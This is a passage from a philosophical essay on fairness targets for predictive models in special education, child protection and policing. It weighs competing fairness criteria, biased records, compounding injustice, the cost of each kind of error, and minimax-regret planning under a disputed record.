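Another reply, drawn from Chouldechova's work, is that a gap in false-positive rates affects people even if no one has applied a double standard. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, the average difference between groups among people who won't re-offend is 12 months times the gap in false-positive rates. With rates of 49% and 30%, that is 2.3 months. In the Broward data, among people who did not re-offend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after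 adjustment for age, sex, criminal record and seriousness of the charge. Whether reducing that burden justifies a less accurate rule is a moral question.

The single cutoff doesn't limit disparity amplification either. A model whose only input was each child's group would score everyone in A at 14% and everyone in B at 10%. With a cutoff of 12%, it would flag all of A and none of B. Corbett-Davies and Goel would blame the missing information, and they criticise a hypothetical bank that judges applicants only by zip code. Their objection is reasonable where better information exists, but a school may not have any.

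A single cutoff holds each group to the same standard only if the scores track true need equally well in each group. If 100 children in each group have a disability, children with those scores of 14% and 10% are equally likely to need help, but the cutoff treats them differently. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that there is "no easy solution" to biased labels. They note that practitioners often predict arrests for violent crime instead of minor crime because arrests for violence are thought to be less distorted, but Fogliato's team found racial differences in the chance of arrest for violent crime as well. A designer who prefers a single cutoff to equalized odds therefore still has to assume that the record is accurate.

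## Ethical arguments for and against each target

A designer who knew how accurate the record was would still need a reason to prefer one fairness target over another. The most familiar reason is that public services exist to meet needs, so they should treat people with equal needs equally.

### Serving need

The argument runs as follows:

1. Special education exists to help children with disabilities, and child protection exists to keep children safe.
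2. Two people with the same need therefore have the same claim on the service, whatever group they belong to.
3. Need may be more common in one group than in another.
4. So a fair system may identify the groups at different rates.

Philosophers disagree about whether unequal error rates show that a system has broken this rule. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that they don't. He imagines people who each hold a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and who go at random into one of two rooms. A program reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. In room A, 12 coins have a 75% chance and 8 have a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 have a 60% chance and 10 have a 40% chance. If the coins land as often as their labels predict, the results are:

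| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Coins the program calls heads | 12 | 10 |
| Heads calls that are right | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Tails that the program calls heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads that the program misses | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Hedden's program uses the only relevant information and ignores the rooms, so it treats nobody worse because of their room. Yet it fails demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, even though heads are equally common in both rooms. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are harder to predict. Calibration is the only one of the eleven statistical tests Hedden considers that his program can't fail. He accepts that failing the others may be evidence of unfairness. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that even failing calibration amounts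 to unfair bias.

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) also rejects equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness, arguing in part that a person has no reason to prefer being in the group with the lower rate. If a court applies one cutoff to everyone, a defendant's rating depends on his own record and wouldn't change if his group's average did.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari defend a principle that supports equal error rates. They hold that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm. If having a disability justifies special education, children with disabilities should be equally likely to get it in every group.

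I find this more convincing than the coin example when the institution could learn more. Nobody can improve the label on a coin, but a school that misses one in ten children with disabilities in group A and four in ten in group B can test B's children more carefully or talk to their parents. If it does neither, B's children have a complaint that the people in room B lack. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a broadly similar reply to Hedden, that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints.

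A harder problem for both sides is that institutions can learn about need only from the disputed record. In Hedden's example, the labels are correct and everyone can see how the coins land. Suppose instead that the labels come from a clerk who records a third of all tails in room A as heads. A coin with a real 40% chance of heads would then be labeled heads 60% of the time. The program would pass a calibration test against the clerk's later records but still predict too many heads in room A. Re-arrest can differ from re-offending in the same way, and Long also distinguishes the two.

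A defender can reply that the aim is still right, even though this makes it hard to reach. People who say that schools have labelled too many Black children as disabled are objecting that schools treat some children as disabled when they are not. That objection makes sense only if treatment should follow need. The reply is sound, but it doesn't give the designer a usable test.

Applying the rule that similar people should receive similar decisions also requires someone to decide what counts as similar, as Binns (2020) points out in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*. An admissions office that believes hardship lowers one group's test scores by 100 points can treat a 1500 from that group as equal to a 1600 from another. This follows the rule and also brings the groups' admission rates closer together. Binns concludes that people who seem to be choosing between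 fairness to individuals and fairness to groups are usually disagreeing about why the groups' scores differ.

### Equal rates and a group's position in society

The legal scholar Owen Fiss suggested in 1976 that judges ask whether a law or practice aggravates the subordinate position of a specially disadvantaged group. This idea is known as the anti-subordination principle. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, develops one strand of it:

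1. When disadvantage follows race or another visible identity, the pattern does harm of its own, on top of the harm that any inequality does.
2. Accurate selection tends to preserve the pattern, because people who have had worse opportunities tend to do worse on whatever an institution measures.
3. So institutions have a moral reason to depart from accurate selection when doing so would weaken the pattern.

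The pattern does harm partly through stereotypes that confirm themselves. If employers expect Black applicants to have fewer skills and hire fewer of them, young Black people have less reason to invest in those skills, and the employers' expectation becomes more accurate. Segregation adds to the harm, because one person's setback also weakens the network that relatives and neighbours rely on. Eidelson's argument would apply even if an institution could predict perfectly who would perform best. He argues that real, imperfect predictions make the problem worse, because future high performers in a disadvantaged group look less like other high performers and are harder to identify.

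This argument supports narrowing a gap only if doing so would leave the disadvantaged group better off. Eidelson gives the example of a bank whose cautious criteria produce very few loans to Black applicants. If looser criteria led many of the new borrowers into foreclosure, he would prefer the original criteria despite the larger disparity.

The same concern is serious where a decision provides help. If lead paint caused 140 children in group A to have a disability, compared with 100 in group B, parity at 100 each leaves 40 of A's children without help. Binns pairs demographic parity with the belief that unjust structures caused the disparity. That makes sense for college places, where discounting the effects of injustice gives more places to the group that suffered it. In special education, the same discounting would take services away from children disabled by an injustice.

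Supporters of anti-subordination don't have to accept that result, since leaving 40 children without help would worsen their group's position. But they can't be sure of this without knowing that the children have disabilities and that the label helps. The principle is no easier to apply in child protection, because removing Black children from safe homes and leaving Black children in homes where they are being hurt both deepen a racial disadvantage.

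Another argument for equal rates is that officials should presume groups have the same level of need unless trustworthy evidence shows otherwise. On this view, a record made by officials whose fairness is in question isn't trustworthy enough, so officials should aim for equal rates until they have better evidence.

But some evidence of unequal need comes from outside the disputed records, such as the National Research Council's findings on low birthweight and lead exposure. People's equal moral worth is no reason to think they have had equal exposure to lead. Fazelpour and Lipton, in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, describe parity measures as measuring how far decisions depart from the equalities we might expect in a fair world. In a fair world, one neighbourhood wouldn't have much more lead paint than another, but schools today have to teach children who grew up around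 lead paint.

A defender can reply that a presumption is supposed to give way to such evidence and still matters where there is none. The presumption is most plausible for burdens such as searches, where the main evidence that one group carries more contraband may come from officers who searched that group more often.

### Compounding injustice

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, gives a reason for restraint that would remain even if everyone agreed about the record. It applies even to what Mitchell and colleagues call societal bias, as when pupils leave an underfunded school with fewer skills and a test correctly shows it. Hellman argues:

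1. An institution compounds an injustice when it bases a decision on that injustice, or on its immediate effects, and thereby makes the victim worse off.
2. The institution then bears some responsibility for the added harm, even though somebody else committed the original wrong.
3. A decision based on accurate data can do this.
4. So there is a moral reason against some decisions even when the data behind them are accurate.

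Her clearest example is a life insurer that charges a woman more because her partner has abused her. The price is accurate, since abused women are more likely to die during the policy, but it makes the woman pay for having been a victim.

If researchers found a perfect measure of re-offending and established that group A re-offends 1.5 times as often as group B, that would settle whether the arrest record overstates the difference. But if discrimination by employers had caused part of the difference, a court that detained people partly because they were unemployed would still add to the harm of that discrimination. Hellman's argument would apply just as strongly, and making the model more accurate wouldn't address it.

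Other considerations can outweigh the reason not to compound an injustice. Hellman thinks someone may leave an abusive partner even if he is abusive because others abused him. By the same reasoning, an agency may have to remove a child who is in serious danger, even if the mother is poor because of discrimination. The mother's history still gives the agency a stronger reason to try paying for housing or childcare first, if that would make the child safe. In special education, supporting a child with lead poisoning doesn't compound the injustice, but putting her in a class with low expectations might.

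People could agree on how many people re-offend and still disagree about why. Hellman replies that people have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the reason to act is stronger the more likely it is that injustice caused the difference between groups. She allows that public policy may require more certainty than an individual decision.

Eidelson doubts that compounding an injustice is a wrong in its own right. He attributes much of the argument's appeal to the ordinary view that we shouldn't make badly off people worse off, whatever caused their situation. A child born with a disability that was nobody's fault has as strong a claim to that concern as one disabled by a landlord's negligence. Hellman limits her claim to injustice because she is more confident about it, but she leaves open whether there is also a reason not to compound misfortune.

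Eidelson's other main objection is that the institution is responding to a person's traits, not to the injustice that caused them. Suppose a state denies early release to prisoners who score badly on a test of violent tendencies, and one man scores badly because he suffered abuse as a child. In Eidelson's view, the state is responding only to the danger he poses and would treat him the same way if his score had another cause, so it isn't using the abuse against him. Hellman still holds that there is a distinct wrong here, and suggests that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions. Her essay adds that an employer chooses its own criteria and how much weight to give each, while knowing that injustice has left some applicants with fewer skills.

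Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen also criticises the duty in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* (Aarhus University). According to the abstract, he argues that some of the duty's intuitive appeal comes illegitimately from a separate "proportionality duty".

I think Eidelson is right that the causal history matters less than Hellman thinks, at least where the institution would use the same criterion in a just world. But this makes less practical difference than it might seem, because Eidelson also thinks that accurate predictions can be a poor basis for allocating opportunities. Hellman and Eidelson differ more over who has a complaint. Eidelson imagines a wealthy recent African immigrant who loses an opportunity because of a generalisation about Black candidates. She may have suffered no earlier injustice for the decision to compound, but the decision still helps sustain the racial pattern.

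The law professor Sandra Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that every prediction assumes the future will resemble the past. If the past was racially unequal, any accurate method will carry that inequality into its forecasts, whether a judge or a computer makes them. Replacing the algorithm with human judgement therefore doesn't solve the problem.

Hedden would object that unequal forecasts needn't be unfair. The unfairness may lie in the society they describe, or in what officials do with them. He compares the problem to a congestion charge that costs poorer drivers a larger share of their income. A city would do better to keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners than to abandon it. He accepts that this kind of remedy is often unavailable, since a company that sells risk scores can't change the tax code. In some of those cases, he sees good reason to modify or abandon an algorithm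 even though it is fair in itself.

Despite their differences, Mayson and Hedden both consider the response to a forecast as well as the forecast itself. Mayson wants officials to respond to risk with support instead of restraint wherever possible. For example, a family with a high score might receive a visit from a nurse instead of an investigator, and a mistaken score would then do much less damage.

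### Inductive risk and the cost of each error

Richard Rudner gave the classic statement of what philosophers call the argument from inductive risk in 1953. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner argued that we should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

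Heather Douglas later extended the argument to decisions made earlier in research, such as how to classify an ambiguous tissue sample. A caseworker makes a similar decision when judging whether an ambiguous bruise counts as abuse, and a model will learn from that judgment.

The errors in schools, child protection and policing differ in kind as well as size:

| Error | Who bears it | Possible harm |
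|---|---|---|
| Missed disability | The child | Years of school without support |
| Unneeded disability label | The child | Lower expectations, perhaps a separate classroom |
| Unneeded removal | The child and her parents | Separation with no gain in safety |
| Child left in danger | The child | Injury or death |
| Baseless search | The person searched | Fear, humiliation, sometimes force |

A school can withdraw a label or evaluate a child again next year, though either has some drawbacks. A child removed from home can return after a few months and still suffer lasting harm, and nobody can undo a child's death. A person who is searched without basis and gains nothing from it has a complaint even if police search every group equally often. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls this kind of complaint non-comparative because it doesn't depend on how anyone else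 fared.

Costs determine the evidence required here much as they determine the cutoff for detention, except that acting counts as harmful only if it is needless. Let *M* be the harm of missing a real need, *U* the harm of acting needlessly, and *p* the chance that the need is real. Acting is the better choice when *p* × *M* is at least (1 − *p*) × *U*, which means when

*p* ≥ *U* / (*U* + *M*).

If missing a disability is four times as bad as evaluating a child needlessly, a school should evaluate every child whose chance of having one is at least 20%. If an unneeded removal is as bad as leaving a child in danger, the agency should remove a child only when the chance of danger is at least 50%. If a baseless search is three times as bad as failing to find a small amount of drugs, police should search only when the chance of finding drugs is at least 75%. People will dispute these weights,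 and officers looking for a gun would need a different one. Long would also set thresholds by the cost of each error.

The same reasoning applies to the dispute about the record. Suppose a planner knows that 100 people in group B have a need. She thinks there is a 75% chance that the number in group A is also 100, and a 25% chance that it is 180. She has to plan for one number or the other, with the weights given above for evaluations and removals:

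| Decision | Expected harm of planning for 100 in A | Expected harm of planning for 180 in A |
|---|---|---|
| Disability evaluation (a miss is 4 times as bad) | 25% × 80 missed × 4 = 80 | 75% × 80 needless × 1 = 60 |
| Removal (both errors equally bad) | 25% × 80 missed × 1 = 20 | 75% × 80 needless × 1 = 60 |

She should plan for 180 evaluations in A but only 100 removals. She would therefore support equal rates for removals and unequal rates for evaluations, although she believes the same things about the record in both cases. She has applied one rule throughout, though someone who saw only her conclusions might accuse her of changing her view of the facts to suit her politics.

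The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner that scientists can avoid these value judgements by reporting probabilities and letting others decide what to do. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct. His answer applies especially well here because a model's 14% estimate depends on somebody's decision to trust the labels.

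People could choose whatever weights justify the policy they already wanted, but stating the weights at least lets others challenge them. The argument also doesn't justify changing the probabilities. The planner evaluates more children in A because a miss would do serious harm, but she should still say that need there is probably 100.

It is hardest to agree on how much weight to give each kind of error in child protection. A mother who lost her son to a mistaken removal will probably weigh the errors differently from a man whom the agency left, as a boy, with a violent father. Each knows something about the harm that the other doesn't, so asking only one would give a distorted answer.

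### Who has to justify a disparity, and who may decide

When nobody can measure need, the outcome of a legal case can depend on who bears the burden of proof, and who should bear it is also a moral question.

The case for requiring the institution to explain a large disparity or change its practice is that people who use public power to impose a burden owe a justification to those who bear it. A large disparity is a sign that this justification may be missing for some of them. The institution also holds the files, so it is better able to investigate than a parent or a driver.

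The main objection is that this favours doing less, which isn't always safer. An agency that has to justify every removal but never has to justify leaving a child at home will wrongly leave more children at home, and those children are unlikely to file complaints. The IDEA rule's risk ratios have the same weakness where schools fail to identify children with disabilities.

One reply is to base the burden of justification on the harm a decision could cause instead of on the disparity. Police should have to justify a search, and a school should have to justify refusing to evaluate a struggling child. A child protection agency should have to give reasons to parents when it removes a child, and to the public when it leaves a child in a home it knows to be dangerous. This approach is more demanding, but it protects parents facing an investigation while still taking the child's interests into account.

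Eidelson distinguishes weaker and stronger versions of the rules against indirect discrimination. The weaker version requires an organisation to show only that a practice best serves its ordinary goals. The stronger version also requires the benefit to be large enough to justify the harm of the disparity. An agency might satisfy the weaker version by showing that its model identifies endangered children better than any alternative. To satisfy the stronger version, it would also have to show that the gain in safety justifies the extra investigations of one group's families.

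Someone still has to choose the weights and decide which account of the record to act on. Binns argues that designers can't avoid making contestable assumptions, but he questions whether they should have the power to make them for everyone else. His earlier article, *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, draws on public reason, an idea John Rawls made prominent in political philosophy. On this view, people who exercise power over others should justify it with reasons that reasonable people could accept despite differing moral and religious outlooks.

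Under public reason, an agency can't defend a score by saying that its staff believe the record is accurate, because reasonable people who have read the research disagree. It could appeal to the aim of preventing serious injury to children, which parents' advocates and child-safety advocates share.

Shared aims may not be enough to select a target. Reasonable people agree that children should be safe and that the state shouldn't break up families without good cause, but they disagree about how to balance the two. A defender of public reason can reply that people who reject a decision may still have reason to accept the procedure that produced it, if the decision-makers heard the objections and answer to the public. Binns says decision-makers may even conclude that the only viable option is not to use such a system. But someone will still have to decide which families to investigate, and that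 person's judgement will also rest on contestable assumptions.

A fair procedure would have to hear from the people harmed by each kind of error. Parents who have been investigated and drivers whom police have repeatedly searched can describe how it affected them and their families. Young children in danger can't attend a hearing, and future crime victims don't yet know who they are, so someone else has to speak for them. Many people have reason to worry about both kinds of error. For example, a resident of a heavily policed neighbourhood may have a son whom officers keep stopping and a neighbour whose shooting they never solved.

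## What a system can aim at while the dispute continues

A school district that wants a screening model this year can't wait for researchers to agree on how many children in group A have a disability. It has eight main options, which differ mostly in what the district must know for each to work.

| Option | What designers need to know | Where it fails | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy past decisions | That the record is accurate | Repeats the record's errors | Hotline scores trained on removals |
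| Equalise rates | That need is equal, and at what level | Denies help to a group with more need | Disabilities caused by lead paint |
| Correct the record by an assumed error | The error's size and direction | A wrong assumption adds a new error | Arrests for drugs and for assault |
| Measure need more directly | A measure independent of the disputed decisions | There may be no such measure | Illness instead of health costs |
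| Predict later harm or benefit | What would have happened under another decision | Decisions hide some outcomes | Foster care in Michigan |
| Choose a rule that is tolerable under every credible account | Which accounts are credible, and the cost of each error | A wide range leaves large errors | Places for group A |
| Only offer help | That the help works and stays voluntary | People it misses get nothing | Extra care for sick patients |
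| Don't build it | That people decide at least as well without it | Existing errors continue | The Latin American model |

### Working from the existing record

Copying past decisions is reasonable where few people dispute them, as with deafness, but riskier elsewhere. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes experiments that changed some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative before training a model. Even weak label bias could noticeably affect fairness, and the model found fewer of that group's true positives. Label bias had a considerably larger effect than having too few members of the group in the data. More records of the same kind are therefore unlikely to help much if a district distrusts its labels.

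When Baumann simulated lending with biased records, requiring equal approval rates removed every group disparity, as measured against the true outcomes. Every other fairness constraint failed because it relied on the biased records. Equal approval rates worked only because the simulation shifted one group's records by a uniform amount, and real errors are rarely so uniform. In Florida, for example, the gap between Black children's actual and predicted rates changed direction depending on the school's racial mix.

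Designers who correct the record by an assumed error can calculate what a wrong assumption would cost. Yeom and Tschantz prove that if a share α of the recorded gap is real, but designers allow only a smaller share α′, the average of the two groups' accuracy rates is at most

1 − ½ × (α − α′) × recorded gap.

Suppose the whole 4-point gap between A and B is real and the designers allow half of it. Accuracy can then be at most 99%. Even that one-point loss could mean that 20 of the 140 children with a disability in A get no help.

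An assumption about how much error the data contain is more useful for testing a conclusion than for repairing the data. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) varied the assumed error in arrest records to see whether a finding about a risk tool's bias still held. In two criminal justice data sets, they found that even small biases in the records could call such findings into question.

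### Measuring illness instead of cost

Better measurement largely settled one dispute of this kind, in health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. The academic hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

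The algorithm didn't use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, as a stand-in for health needs, and did so about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to have average costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

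Both results are possible because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An accurate forecast of cost would therefore understate Black patients' illness. Obermeyer's team suggests several reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

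The researchers simulated swaps at the cutoff to measure the effect on selection. They compared a White patient just above the cutoff with a Black patient just below it, and gave the Black patient the place if she had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

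A hospital shouldn't expect a new model to produce the 46.5% figure, because the simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which a model would have to predict. The researchers also trained three real models, identical except for what they predicted:

| Prediction target | Black share of the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
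|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share but had a much smaller effect on how well the models predicted costs or illness. Doctors, who made the final enrollment decisions, corrected little of the bias. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised the figure to 29.2%.

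The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with an index of cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Better data could do this because the programme was meant for patients with complex health needs, and the hospital already had evidence of illness that didn't depend on spending, such as blood sugar readings. But patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. If that is more common among Black patients, even the new target understates their need. The hospital would still have to choose between avoidable costs and chronic conditions as the target, which is partly a choice about what the programme is for.

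In special education and child protection, a "better" measure of need may just be a second opinion on the same disputed judgement. No blood test can detect a learning disability, and US law requires schools to ask why a child can't read as well as whether she can. Even specialists disagree when they read the same report, as the school psychologists did about emotional disturbance. In neglect cases, someone has to decide whether an empty refrigerator reflects a parent's conduct or a lack of money. Hospital records can reveal injuries, but not a child who goes hungry without ever needing a doctor.

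### Predicting harm or benefit

Designers could instead predict how much a service would help each person. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. This assumption lets them predict need instead of estimating the service's effect, which is harder, but it can be wrong. One child may have a severe disability that the school's programme barely helps, while another has mild difficulties and would learn to read within a year with the programme's help. A model of benefit would rank the second child higher, even though the first has the greater need. Someone who thinks the worst-off child has the strongest claim would object to that ranking even if the model's predictions were accurate.

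Predicting benefit avoids one part of the special education dispute. If tutoring would help a child read, the school can offer it without knowing whether her difficulty comes from a disability or bad teaching. Benefit is therefore a sensible target for ordinary tutoring, but it can't replace the legal test for special education, which depends on disability.

Benefit is hard to measure because it is the difference between two outcomes, and each child experiences only one of them. Studies such as those in Texas and Michigan estimate this difference for borderline cases. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) objects that researchers study some effects of this kind because they can estimate them, even though the effects don't matter for policy. This objection seems too harsh where a tool would mainly change borderline decisions, but it is a fair warning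 against using those estimates for a child in obvious danger.

Later harm is easier to define than benefit, and the Colorado hotline trial showed that researchers can judge a tool by injuries treated in hospitals. But a model trained to predict those injuries will treat a child as safe even if she avoided injury only because the agency removed her from her home.

### Reporting a range

Manski's alternative, partial identification, is to report every value that fits the data and some defensible assumptions, rather than add assumptions until only one value is left. He calls contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions "dueling certitudes," a phrase that fits the more confident claims on both sides of the special education debate.

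The simplest range comes from filling in the missing outcomes in the two most extreme ways:

known positives ≤ true total ≤ known positives + missing cases.

This is where the Michigan range of 139 to 181 Black children at risk per 1,000 came from. Ten times as many cases would reduce sampling error, but the range would be just as wide if the removal rate stayed the same. Only better data or another assumption can narrow it.

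Manski gives an example of an assumption that narrows the range of possible answers. Records from three clinicians put their patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the three have similar patients, the true figure must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. The Michigan study gains precision in a related way, because offices assign cases to investigators almost at random. An investigator who removes 1% of children leaves a range only one percentage point wide. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, so the clinicians' narrower range is only as credible as the assumption that their patients are similar.

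A narrow range can therefore reflect a strong assumption. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) studied how race, age and sex affect COMPAS scores in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*. They used the data and background knowledge to draw a diagram of possible causes, then estimated the range of effects consistent with it. Factors that accompany race without being caused by it, possibly including where a person lives, raised the chance of a high score by 23 to 27 percentage points for African-American defendants. For sex, the corresponding range was about −13 to +15 points, so even the direction was unclear.

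The diagram behind the seemingly precise result for race has no causal path from race to the score, even through criminal history. The whole raw gap of 25 points therefore has to come from factors that accompany race. Someone who thinks discriminatory policing gives Black defendants longer records would draw a different diagram and might get a different range.

Sometimes a range is enough to make a decision. Suppose a court detained 30 of 100 defendants with similar files and released the other 70, of whom 10 re-offended. A model that predicts all 100 would re-offend if released is wrong about at least 60 of them, even if all 30 detained defendants would have re-offended. A model that predicts none would re-offend is wrong about at most 40. The second model is more accurate whatever the detained defendants would have done.

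Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, develop this reasoning for two groups. They fill in the missing outcomes in the way most favourable to the existing model. If the model still isn't among the best available, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups whatever the missing outcomes are, without widening the gap in positive decisions. That could help a challenger in a disparate-impact case who has to show that a better alternative exists.

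Liu and colleagues also show that the range shrinks to a single answer if outcomes are missing at random among people with the same recorded facts. This assumption is doubtful if judges detain people because of something they saw in court. Their method handles missing outcomes but doesn't correct false ones, so if the released defendants' records show re-arrest instead of re-offending, a model could pass this test and still be worse at predicting crime.

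### A target that is tolerable under every account

Once designers have a range, they can look for a decision that won't turn out very badly anywhere in that range. Economists call the gap between a decision's result and the best achievable result its regret. Under the minimax-regret rule, designers choose the decision whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose true need in A is either 100 or 180, and nobody can say which is more likely. A model ranks the children perfectly, so that everyone with a disability comes before everyone without one, and the district only has to decide how many places to provide. With 140 places, it gives 40 unneeded labels if need is 100 and misses 40 children if need is 180. The table gives the largest possible loss for each number of places, counting the less serious error as 1:

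| Places in A | Errors equally bad | A missed child 3 times as bad | An unneeded label 3 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 240 | 80 |
| 120 | 60 | 180 | **60** |
| 140 | **40** | 120 | 120 |
| 160 | 60 | **60** | 180 |
| 180 | 80 | 80 | 240 |

The district should provide 140 places if the errors are equally bad, 160 if missing a child is three times as bad, and 120 if an unneeded label is three times as bad. With *M* for the harm of missing a child and *U* for the harm of an unneeded label, the general answer is

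places = (*U* × lowest credible need + *M* × highest credible need) / (*U* + *M*).

The facts and the model are the same in each column, so the district's value judgement sets the target. The figure of 140 matches the number of labels in the record only by coincidence. If the highest credible need were 220, equal weights would give a target of 160.

The planner put a 75% chance on a need of 100 and counted a miss as four times as bad as a needless evaluation. She chose 180, which has an expected harm of 60 and a worst case of 80. The minimax-regret choice is 164, which has a harm of 64 in either case, so she would accept slightly more expected harm for a better worst case. Planning for 180 is reasonable if she trusts her 75%, but 164 is easier to defend if that figure is a guess that half her colleagues reject.

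The rule gives the most extreme accounts all the influence, so an advocate can move the target by getting an implausible figure accepted as credible. It can also fit badly with later evidence. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives cases in which a minimax-regret rule, fixed before anyone saw the data, could withhold a treatment despite strong evidence in its favour, or provide one whose estimated effect was negative. A reasonable decision-maker might then want to abandon the rule.

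The example also assumes that the model ranks children without error. Real rankings contain mistakes, so some of the 140 places would go to children without a disability even if 180 children had one. Setting a separate number of places for each racial group also uses race explicitly, which may be unlawful even where the calculation supports it.

When the uncertainty is about which of two services works better, an agency can divide people between them. Suppose the usual service keeps 80–90% of children safe and a new one keeps 70–95% safe. The new service could be better by up to 15 points or worse by up to 20. Manski's formula gives the new service

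15 / (15 + 20) = 43% of cases.

This limits the damage if either service turns out to be worse. If the agency also assigns the cases at random, it can find out which is better. Few people would accept random assignment for a child in immediate danger, but it may be acceptable when the choice is between two kinds of voluntary support.

### Offering only help, or building nothing

An unneeded flag does much less harm when a tool only offers help, since a family can decline a nurse's visit. But the tool still needs a sound target. The programme that Obermeyer's team studied offered only help, but it didn't have enough places for everyone, so the algorithm's bias deprived sick Black patients of places. If a service has room for everyone who wants it, the agency can advertise it and may not need a model.

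Accepting help can also count against a family later. The Allegheny hotline tool used records of public benefits and treatment, so a parent who accepted support could raise her family's future score. An agency that promises to use a tool only to offer help should keep its records out of investigations, preferably by law. Otherwise the families who most fear the agency will have good reason to refuse help.

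The case against building a tool depends on what the tool would replace. Without one, people make the decisions, and they may be working from the same record. Before Allegheny had its tool, screeners already investigated reports about Black children more often, and in Colorado, injuries fell when workers could see a score.

That case is strongest where a mistake would be a serious burden and nobody can check whether the tool works. The Latin American system scored millions of children, and its auditors had no independent measure of harm. An agency in that position could improve its records and train its staff before adopting a tool. It could also decide against a tool if even the best compromise target would cause more harm than the agency is willing to risk.

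### A procedure for a disputed record

A district that goes ahead could do so in four steps:

1. Publish the account of the record it is acting on, who chose it, and how bad it considers each error.
2. Report the tool's results under every credible rival account. For group A, that means publishing how many children the tool would miss or needlessly flag if need were 100, 140 or 180.
3. Collect evidence that doesn't depend on the original decisions.
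4. Write down, before that evidence arrives, which results would change the target or end the tool's use.

For the third step, the district could re-evaluate a random sample of children, including children without labels. The new evaluators should not see the earlier decision, and where possible a second team should judge the results without knowing the child's race. Suppose they evaluate 70 of the 140 labelled children in A and 172 of the 860 unlabelled ones:

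| | In A | Evaluated | Found to have a disability | Estimate for all of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 140 | 70 | 50 | 100 |
| Unlabelled | 860 | 172 | 8 | 40 |

The estimated total is 140, the same as the record, but 40 children without a disability had a label and 40 children with a disability had none. An audit that compared only totals would have missed these errors. Because the sample is small, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 115 to 165, but 100 and 180 are unlikely.

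If the district had already decided that missing a child was three times as bad as giving an unneeded label, its target would fall from 160 places to about 152. The district needs to set this weight beforehand, because otherwise officials who dislike the result could change the weight instead of the target. It should also re-evaluate children in B, because it has so far assumed that their record is accurate without checking it.

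Refusals could undo much of this work. Each unlabelled child in the sample represents five children, so if the families of 17 of the 172 unlabelled children declined, and nobody knew whether those 17 had disabilities, the upper end of the range would rise by another 85 children. To reduce refusals, it would be worth paying families for their time and evaluating children at school.

The evaluators could also share the schools' assumptions. If they count every poor reader as disabled, their results will reflect one side's view of the dispute. They should record separately whether a child needs help with reading and whether she meets the legal definition of a disability. The district could then publish both totals, and people who disagree about the definition could still use the results.

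Random re-evaluation is harder to justify in child welfare and policing. A child welfare agency can ask a second team to review a random sample of the reports it screened out, with names and race removed, but it shouldn't investigate families at random when nobody has reported them. Police could learn how many drivers carry contraband by searching a random sample, but the searches would place the same burden on innocent people that the research is meant to reduce. Surveys of crime victims would be less intrusive, but they can't measure offences that have no victim to interview.
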